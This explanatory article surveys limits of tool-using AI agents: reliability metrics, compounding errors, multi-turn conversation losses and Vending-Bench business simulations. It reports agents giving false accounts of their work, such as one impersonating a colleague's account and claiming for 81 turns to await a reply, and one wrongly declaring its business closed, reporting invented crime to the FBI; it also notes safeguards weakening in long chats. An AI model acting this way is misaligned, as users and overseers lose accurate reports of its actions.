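# Limits of chatbots that use tools: long conversations, tabletop role-play, trading and physical devices

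## How a chatbot acts through tools, and how its reliability is measured

A chatbot is a program that answers messages with text from a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Developers increasingly connect such models to outside software, so that generated text can place an order with a broker, edit a file or move a robot arm. A model that repeatedly reads a situation, chooses an action and receives the result is called an *agent*.

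The abilities of agents are very uneven. OpenAI released a model in September 2026 and, in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credited it with helping to solve mathematical problems that had long stood open. Leading models can also finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, according to the latest measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). Yet when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested current models on a simulated robot in November, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026).

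Part of the explanation is that errors are easier to recover from in some tasks than in others. A mathematician can run a model a hundred times and keep the one proof that a proof checker accepts. But when a robot drops a plate, it has changed the room and must continue from there. The equipment that connects a model to its surroundings also matters, because the model can respond only to the input it receives and do only what its tools allow.

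The difficulty differs across the four areas. In long conversations, and in simulated businesses that run for months, a model has to remember facts and goals from much earlier. In tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, it also has to follow rules and track numbers that change every round. In live markets, each trade risks money at prices the agent does not control. With robots and laboratory equipment, the model has to work with cameras, motors and objects that slip.

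### One stock order, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy ten shares of a company if the price is below $50, and to report back. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and a trading agent can work the same way.

The software around the model, called the *harness*, first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools with the arguments each one accepts, information about the surroundings, and the user's request. For a trading agent, the tools might be `get_quote`, `place_order` and `get_positions`. The harness sends the prompt to the model as tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and the model replies with more tokens. The reply is either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a *tool call*, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments.

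Here the reply is a call to `get_quote`. The model has no connection to the market, so the harness reads the call, queries the broker, appends the price ($49.60, say) to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model then generates a `place_order` call for ten shares at no more than $50. Each exchange between the model and a user or environment is a *turn*.

Now the broker replies that six shares have been bought and four are still waiting for a seller. The user's request did not cover this case, and it might be reasonable for the agent to wait, cancel the remainder or report a partial purchase. Reporting that it has bought ten shares would be a failure, even though the order was valid and the message was well written. For this reason, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, graded agents on simulated office work by the records they left in the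 database. Many failed attempts in their tests ended normally after valid actions.

A lost reply is even harder to handle. Ordinary trading software resends the same order with the same identifier, and the broker discards the duplicate. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a model writes its request afresh. The second version may therefore differ from the first, and the broker may not recognise it as a duplicate and fill both orders, leaving the user with twenty shares.

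### What the model has in front of it

In this design the model keeps no information between calls. The harness has to resend everything the model should take into account, so the prompt grows with every quote, order and message. This growth is limited by the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can use in one call. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can exhaust it.

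Harnesses deal with a full context window in several ways, and each loses something different. The crudest is truncation, which drops the oldest text. In the trading example, that could remove the user's $50 limit while keeping a dozen stale price quotes. A more selective method is to clear only some old tool results. Anthropic recommends in its developer guidance dropping results that the agent can fetch again, while keeping a record that the call took place. Old quotes are better candidates for this than the price at which an order went through, unless the broker's records remain available.

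Codex uses *compaction*. Once the conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items. In early versions, the replacement was a written summary. *Scroll* (2026), a blog article on Codex, stresses that any detail a summary omits is gone from the agent's working context. For example, "Bought shares in the morning" is accurate but useless for calculating a profit. A *memory file* avoids this by keeping notes in storage outside the context window. It works only if the agent writes down the right things and later looks them up.

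Kundel (2026), in *Codex, Behind the Harness*, lists the harness's jobs as assembling context, exposing tools, managing execution and carrying state between interactions. The harness can greatly affect a model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the adapted harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations.

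Harnesses can also fail by themselves. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Someone reading only the answer would have blamed the model. Strictly, a test result in any of the four areas applies to a model and its harness together, on a given date.

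### Average, best case and reliability

Models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore repeat each task and report up to three figures.

*Average success* is the share of all attempts that succeed. *Best-case success*, written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds. It suits work like programming, where automatic tests can pick out the good attempt. The strict measure of *reliability*, written pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) proposed it for work such as customer service, where a company cannot run an agent several times on the same request and keep the best result.

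If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark's score is the mean over all tasks. With eight successes in ten attempts, average success is 80%. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 28 contain two successes, so pass^2 is 62%. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 98%.

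Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in reliability. If one agent always solves the same half of its tasks and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on every task, both average 50%. Over three attempts, the first agent's pass^3 (success on all three) and pass@3 (success on at least one) are both 50%, while the second agent's are 12.5% and 87.5%. An employer could give the first agent only the tasks it solves and leave the rest to people, but someone would have to check all of the second agent's work. *Claw-Eval* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on performance and pass^k as a lower bound. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) takes a low pass^k alongside a high pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance.

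Real agents fall between these extremes. Li and colleagues ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. The smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of attempts, completing 89.4% of tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. If Claude Opus 5 had had the same 66.5% chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only about three tasks in 10,000, so its failures must have been concentrated on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar pattern for an agent built on the 2025 model GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near the limit of its ability, always failed on another third and varied on the rest.

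Consistency also differs from competence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the consistency of outcomes as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on one task. A task scores 1 when p is 0 or 1, and 0 when p is one half. An agent that fails every time therefore gets a perfect score, so the score is meaningful only alongside the success rate. The paper includes three other properties in its account of reliability: robustness to small changes in wording or data, the ability to signal when failure is likely, and limits on the harm a failure does. It found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy across 15 models.

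### How small errors add up

Repeating a task tests an agent's reliability across attempts. Even a single attempt at a *long-horizon task*, one whose success depends on many linked steps, gives the agent many chances to go wrong.

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one error ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. At 99% per step, 100 steps succeed with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how long a task can be before success falls below a chosen level s:

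H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A chatbot that gets each step right 99% of the time has even odds of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same odds on a task of about 693 steps. The improvement is less than one percentage point and would hardly show in a test of single questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

Fixing errors has the same effect as making fewer of them. If the agent still errs on one step in a hundred but catches and fixes nine errors in ten before they do damage, the rate of lasting errors drops to one in a thousand, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%. A simple habit such as calling `get_positions` after each order could therefore improve reliability as much as a far better model would, if the check catches the errors that matter and the agent acts on the result.

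The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to fail and that the steps are independent. Neither assumption holds in practice, for reasons that raise the result in some cases and lower it in others.

A model's earlier errors can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of planted errors rose, even though the history stayed the same length. Versions of Qwen3 trained to write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect.

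Longer tasks can still reduce accuracy. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models a short and a long version of the same problem, with identical opening steps. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared opening steps. The largest part of the loss came from the longer lists the models had to consult. A success rate measured on short tasks may therefore not reliably predict accuracy on the same steps in a longer task.

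Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and never produce an error, while the other half have a 2% error rate per step. The average is still 1%, but about 57% of 100-step runs now succeed instead of 37%. The error rate also seems to fall during the run, from 1% at the start to about 0.2% after 100 steps, because most of the hard runs have already failed by then, not because any task has become easier.

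Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fitted a constant failure rate, under which an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that success rates at different task lengths cannot show which is right, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve of success rates even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. Tasks do differ in difficulty. In 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent, according to a calculation that Zhao takes from Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

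The assumption about repair is the weakest. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. After the first mistakes, the agent had no fresh chance to succeed because it kept acting on the same false belief.

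Other runs showed the same pattern. The researchers had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, in which the original error typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on the contradiction. These figures are weak evidence of how often agents repair their errors in general, because the sample of failed runs excludes any that recovered fully. Agents can succeed despite some errors. For example, *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found process errors in 36.9% of successful runs by agents that search for and compile information.

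According to Wang and colleagues, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have rescued only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have carried out again.

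## Conversations that unfold over many turns

An agent can spoil a long run of work by acting on one early false belief, and the same can happen in an ordinary conversation without tools. People seldom state everything they want at once. They might ask for a playlist, then name the artists, then say how long it should be. If a chatbot guesses the missing details and answers straight away, its guess becomes part of the text from which the model generates every later reply.

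Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. The study first appeared in May 2025 and won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's project page, *Lost in Conversation*.

### One request, split into pieces

The researchers took instructions from existing tests of six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, generating tool calls, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of about twenty documents. For each task, they cut 90 to 120 instructions into pieces they call shards.

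In one of the maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to stockpile 60. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The rate, the target and the melting come in separate messages. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will give three hours. When a later message adds the melting, which removes eight snowballs an hour, the model has to abandon that answer and work out the correct one, five hours.

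A second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing the piece that best fit the conversation, so it could answer a clarifying question with the relevant fact. The model being tested got no warning that information would come gradually. The software graded each complete answer, and the conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out. The model could therefore make several attempts and get credit for the best one, which it could not do when it received everything in one message.

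Two control conditions used a single message. One gave the original instruction, and the other listed all the pieces as bullet points to check whether the rewording alone lowered scores. Scores on the bulleted version averaged 95.1% of those on the original, so the rewording had little effect.

When the same pieces arrived one per turn, scores were 39% lower on average than with the original instruction. This figure comes from more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were then among the best available. Every model lost about a third to a half of its score. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Two models that reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

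To test whether the losses depended on using very small pieces, the researchers also divided 31 instructions into two to eight parts. Splitting an instruction into just two parts caused large losses in both models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But translation showed no loss when the user supplied a document two sentences at a time. A model can translate each new pair of sentences without changing its earlier work, whereas a new condition on a database query may change the whole query.

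### Aptitude and unreliability

An average can fall because a model's best work gets worse or because its results vary more from one run to the next. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times per model and condition, and calculated two figures from the scores S:

aptitude A = 90th percentile of S

unreliability U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Suppose a model captions the same table ten times from a single message and scores 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95 and 95. Its mean is 88, its aptitude is 95 and its unreliability is 95 − 80 = 15. When the request is split over several turns, it scores 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 90 and 90. The mean drops to 63 and unreliability rises to 90 − 30 = 60, but aptitude falls only to 90, so on a good run the model is nearly as capable as before.

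When an instruction was split across several messages instead of given in one, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same split instruction differed by about 50 points.

These measures are coarse for the four tasks on which an answer scores either 0 or 100. A model that solves a problem in eight of ten runs and one that solves it in three of ten both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. The success rate can therefore fall sharply without changing aptitude. The conclusion that models become erratic rather than less able depends partly on this choice of measure.

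Making the generated text less random does not solve the problem. When temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero for both the model and the simulated user, GPT-4o's unreliability was about 3 points for single messages but still about 30 for split requests. Even at zero, models do not always produce identical text, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

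### Where the conversations went wrong

Laban and colleagues found four patterns in the records, the clearest of which was answering too soon. On the Python and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 points when the model made its first full attempt in the first fifth of the turns, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth.

Models also built on their own wrong answers. Each new attempt tended to be longer than the last, as if the model had patched the old solution instead of starting again from the user's requirements. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer when they came from a split conversation.

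In the summaries, the models neglected documents from the middle of the conversation. After eight turns of incoming documents, 20% of citations were to documents from the last turn and 13% to those from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. The fourth pattern was wordiness. On five of the six tasks, the conversations with the shortest replies scored 10–50% higher than those with the longest. The researchers suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model may later mistake for the user's requests.

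These are correlations, and some could have other explanations. For instance, a model that waits before answering also has more of the facts by the time it answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the influence of earlier replies directly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They replayed nearly 3,000 finished conversations, keeping the user's messages unchanged but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, recovering only about a seventh of what the models had lost through splitting. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also found a partial recovery on maths problems after removing past replies.

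The average effect is small because large improvements and declines partly cancel out. Erasing the model's replies raised scores on tool calls by 22 points but lowered them on Python functions by 13, perhaps because a partly correct program is a useful draft. On pass-or-fail tasks, it turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. The model's own replies are therefore one cause of the losses, but a harness that deleted all of them would also make some results worse.

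### Repeating what the user has already said

If scattered information is the problem, software could restate it in one place. Laban and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on four of the tasks. In one, they ran the conversation as before, then used a final message to tell the model that its earlier solutions were wrong and restate every piece of information. In the other, each message repeated all the earlier pieces along with the new one.

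| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a full restatement | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

For GPT-4o, the final restatement recovered about half of the loss, but it isn't a realistic remedy because no one can know in a real conversation which message will be the last. Repeating the pieces at every turn is realistic and recovered about a fifth. GPT-4o's average rose by only one point when a sentence was added to its standing instructions saying that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification.

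The last two rows of the table also give evidence about the cause. By the end of those conversations, the model had a complete, recent list of the requirements, yet it still did worse than a model given only the list, so the rest of the conversation made its performance worse. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose chat has gone wrong to ask the chatbot to consolidate everything they have told it, and then to paste the result into a new chat.

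### Users who change their minds

In the split-instruction test, the simulated user adds details but does not take anything back. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, a Microsoft study (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026), added users who correct themselves, such as by asking for a restaurant in New York and then specifying Brooklyn, and users who switch tasks, such as from finding a restaurant to booking a table.

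This is hard to test because the tester must know the right answer at the end of the conversation. The researchers therefore started from problems with known answers and built each conversation backwards, so that the user's final request was always the original problem. In earlier turns, the user might leave out a detail, give a value and later correct it, or ask for a related task. In the main experiment, each kind of change occurred twice, making seven turns in all.

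GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school maths, from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on research questions that require searching, and from 86% to 80% on repairing real software. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 16 points on maths but only two on software repair. Three of the nine models, including GPT-5.1, dropped to zero on software repair. At least part of that drop came from the test's limit of 100 tool calls per turn, which GPT-5.1 and others used up, mostly on reading code. Two other models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, were allowed 200 calls, so the comparison between models on this task is uneven.

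On maths, task switches lowered scores the most. GPT-5.5 scored 87.5% when the user changed tasks, compared with 96.0% when the user only withheld details and 97.0% when the user only made corrections. These problems come from the same collection as those on which GPT-4.1 had lost 21 points in the earlier study. The newer conversations withheld fewer details, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but revealing a simple maths problem gradually appears to do much less harm than it used to. In the search task, withholding details alone still cut GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 46%.

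There seem to be two partial explanations for why switches hurt performance so much. One is that the model loses track of what the user currently wants. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's request after each turn, it was right 98% of the time after two added details but 82% after two switches. The other is that older material still affects the model's answer even when it has the right request. To test this, the researchers restated the correct current request at every turn. In database conversations with task switches, this raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached from a single message.

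Changes to the user's requirements lower chatbots' scores much more than the number of turns does. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared conversations in which the user repeatedly replaced and withdrew requirements with equally long ones in which the user gave the whole task at the start and then only confirmed it. The average score was 0.778 when the task came in a single message, 0.734 in the long conversations without changes and 0.469 in those with changes. All eight models in their main test did worse when the requirements changed. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, fully solved 59% of the tasks from a single message and 18% in the hardest conversations.

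Programming constantly involves this kind of revision. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight turns of changing requirements. Depending on the model, the code lost some previously correct behaviour in 40% to 73% of tasks, and later turns rarely restored it. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and runs benchmarks, likewise found that models had more trouble editing their own earlier versions than following instructions or recalling information.

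### How much newer models lose

Laban's team repeated the original experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that the average accuracy loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The largest gains were in Python, where some models lost only 10–20%.

Li and colleagues, who also ran the experiment with erased replies, published a rerun in September 2026 that included more recent models. On a scale of 0 to 100, splitting the instructions lowered scores by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Unlike the original researchers, they graded only the last answer, so their figures can be compared with each other but not with the 39%. The results suggest modest progress over about two years.

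The size of the loss also depends on the task. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied the method to questions whose answers require facts from several documents. Across ten models and 1.5 million simulated conversations, answer quality fell by 11.7% on average, and the gap between good and bad runs widened by 47%. Part of the loss came from the search software, which found less relevant documents when questions were worded conversationally. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points, while Google's much smaller Gemma-4-31B lost 0.7, although its results became more variable. Language models evidently do not have to lose track of a conversation, and a higher score on single questions does not guarantee a smaller loss.

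Training can remove much of the problem, at least on narrow tasks. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that trains models to answer a maths problem split across several messages as well as they answer a complete one. Before training, splitting the problem reduced the models' performance by at least 31%. Training recovered between 75% and 100% of that loss, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task with little further adaptation. The smallest model lost some of its ability to answer problems given in a single message.

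GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 are the newest models in these split-instruction tests, and both are older than GPT-6 Astra. *ToolTurns* (November 2026) ran a somewhat different test, giving agents a series of related requests that required tools. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. But the follow-ups differed from the opening requests, and the model that graded them did not see evidence the agent had gathered earlier, so the decline cannot be attributed to the conversation alone.

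### Whether the simulated users exaggerate the problem

In most of these experiments, the simulated user doesn't object to a wrong answer. It supplies the next fact, and the model may treat the lack of complaint as approval. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, therefore argue that the fault lies in the interaction and not in the model's ability. They point out that developers train helpful chatbots to make reasonable guesses, and that a real user would correct a bad one.

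Their argument separates understanding a request from carrying it out. If C is the conversation so far, I a possible intention of the user and R the reply, then

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

where the sum runs over all possible intentions. The first factor, carrying out a known request, stays as good as it was in the single-message test. The second, inferring the request, gets worse, because people leave things out. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap: a model cannot recover information that is absent from the conversation, and can only fall back on what an average user would want. They propose a second model that learns from past failures how a user tends to phrase things, and rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction.

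The first part of this argument is persuasive, but the conclusion does not fit the original experiment. The user has revealed every necessary fact by the last turn, and models that receive the same facts in one list score nearly as well as with the original instruction. The models fail to combine the facts correctly when they arrive over several turns. Training also succeeded in *Found in Conversation*, which counts against the claim that it cannot help.

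It is less certain how much an objection from the user would help. The closest test is the final restatement in Laban's study, which told the model that its earlier answers were wrong. This recovered about half the loss in GPT-4o, which suggests that users who complain and repeat themselves would do noticeably better than the simulated users, who did not object, though not as well as users who start again.

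Laban and colleagues think their simulation is, if anything, easier for models than real conversation, because its user eventually mentions everything and never gives up or misunderstands. They cite an experiment in which hired annotators had a complete instruction to reproduce through a chat interface, and conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. Evidence from real people's messages also suggests that performance declines over a conversation, but it is harder to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions, found that GPT-5's average score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. The follow-up questions may simply have been harder, and there is no single-message version to compare them with. The 39% is therefore best read as the result of a stress test with an unusually passive user, not as an estimate of how often everyday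 chats go wrong.

### Other things that go wrong in long chats

Laban's conversations all stayed below 20,000 tokens, and most stayed below 8,000, well within the context window of any leading model. Very long inputs cause a separate loss of accuracy, often called *context rot*, which can occur even in a single message. In 2025 the database company Chroma gave 18 models questions about a user's past chats. The models answered more accurately when given only the relevant extracts, about 300 tokens, than when given a full history of about 113,000. Larger context windows have not removed the effect. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey on a technical blog, points to a decline in GPT-5.4's accuracy beyond 256,000 tokens in a test of finding particular items in a long conversation. Putting all the requirements into one message helps when a request would otherwise be split across turns, but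 it does not prevent context rot if that message is very long.

A chatbot can also stop behaving like the character its developer assigned it, which researchers call *persona drift*. In a 2024 experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues gave chatbots standing instructions about how to behave, let them talk to each other, and used test questions to check whether they still followed the instructions. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly within eight rounds. Both models are now old, so the result doesn't show how strong the effect is today. A chatbot that drops its assigned manner may still answer every question correctly, so the result isn't evidence about accuracy either.

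Safeguards can also weaken. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's protections worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. In the company's example, ChatGPT might correctly refer a user who mentions suicidal intent to a hotline at first, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period. The model may have understood the user in such a case, and tests that grade only whether answers are correct would miss the failure.

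Developers knew of such problems before any of these studies. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, users published long conversations in which it had become hostile or declared its love for them. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day. Within days it raised the limits to six and 60. Starting a new session cleared the chatbot's earlier replies, but also everything the user had explained to it.

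## Simulated businesses that run for months

An agent that runs a business cannot start over as easily as a user can open a new chat when one goes wrong. It has goods on order, prices to manage and bills to pay, and what it should do today depends on what it did weeks ago. Simulated businesses are therefore a useful test of *coherence*, which means keeping goals, facts and actions consistent over a long run.

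Most of these tests score an agent by the money it has at the end. An agent may end up with little because it loses track of its business, for example by forgetting an order or giving up halfway through the year. It may also remember everything and work steadily, but pay its suppliers too much every week. The final balance can't distinguish these failures, so the record of what the agent did matters as much as the score.

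### A vending machine and $500

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine, and charged them $2 a day. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents.

The agent could search the web, send and read email, and check its bank balance and storeroom. To stock the machine, set prices or collect the cash, it had to send written instructions to a second agent, which stood in for a human helper. To buy goods, it had to find a wholesaler, ask by email what it sold, and place an order with a delivery address and an account number. The goods arrived a few days later. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote the wholesalers' replies using real information about each firm. A formula calculated each item's sales from its price, the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety on offer.

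The harness showed the agent only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. To make up for this, the agent could keep notes in a scratchpad and two kinds of database. A run lasted 2,000 messages, or ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth: its cash, the money still in the machine, and unsold goods at their wholesale price.

A *human baseline* is the score people reach on the same task under stated conditions. Here it came from one person with no prior knowledge of the simulation, who used the same tools as the models for five hours and finished with $844. Over five runs per model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, while the other seven models averaged less than the person.

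Individual runs differed widely from the averages. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. The person did only one run, so we can't tell how much human scores vary, although the person thought bankruptcy very unlikely in any number of attempts. The totals also cover different lengths of time, since the human session reached only day 67 and Sonnet kept selling until day 102 on average.

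### From a delivery date to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, began to go wrong over a delivery. Suppliers emailed an expected arrival date for each order. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had already arrived, although they might come later in the day. It told its helper to stock the machine, and the helper reported errors because the storeroom was empty.

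The agent treated the errors as a system failure, although it could have waited or checked the storeroom again. It had also misread the rules and expected the run to end after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days without paying the fee. It searched for emergency contacts, wrote to an executive team that did not exist, and then announced that the business had closed.

The simulation kept charging a $2 daily fee. Because the agent believed it had shut the business down, it treated the fee as theft and reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. The harness kept sending an automatic message telling it to continue its mission. The agent replied that no business existed, then that the laws of physics made the business impossible, and eventually it sent nothing. By its own tally, thieves had taken $24 and another $476 was under attack, which was enough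 to pay the fee for 238 more days.

Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and shortened its legal deadlines from 30 days to one second. Agents rarely recovered, but one running Gemini 2.0 Flash did. It declared its business dead and wrote stories about its despair for hundreds of messages, then noticed that a delivery email was dated later than its attempt to restock. It went back to work and made some sales.

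All the models also used their tools less as the weeks passed. Removing the daily fee did not help GPT-4o mini sell more, and the agent often just waited for the next day.

### Whether a full memory caused the failures

Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that the 30,000-token memory limit caused the collapse. They compared the average day on which each of the nine models stopped selling with the average day on which its memory filled up. If a full memory caused the collapse, models whose memory filled later should also have kept selling for longer. The correlation was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before. When the researchers varied the limit for GPT-4o mini, it did worse with larger memories than with smaller ones.

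This is good evidence that agents don't break down at the moment their memory fills, but forgetting may still have done harm. Once an agent reached the limit, the harness dropped the oldest text at every step, so the agent could lose an important fact weeks later. Nine averages are also too few to detect a modest effect. But the delivery mistake could happen without any forgetting, because the agent acted on an email it had read only days before.

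### What Vending-Bench 2 changed

Andon Labs also runs real vending machines with AI agents, and it used that experience to make the simulation harsher. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but it must run the business for a full year unless it goes bankrupt. It has better tools for notes and reminders. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or offer one thing and deliver another. Even honest ones try to get as much as they can, so the agent has to bargain. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can close, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The score is the bank balance at the end.

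A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), lists the test at about 2,000 turns and the other benchmarks at 175 or fewer.

In February 2026 the best scores were near $8,000. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached $8,018, which ranked eighth on the leaderboard of September 23. The next day, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added several newer models. The table shows selected results from both pages.

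| Model | Developer | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $8,018 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

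These are averages of only five or six runs, so small gaps between models mean little. Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Claude Opus 5, far more than its lead over Opus 4.7. But there is a clear overall rise of about $820 a month in the results of the best model available at the time.

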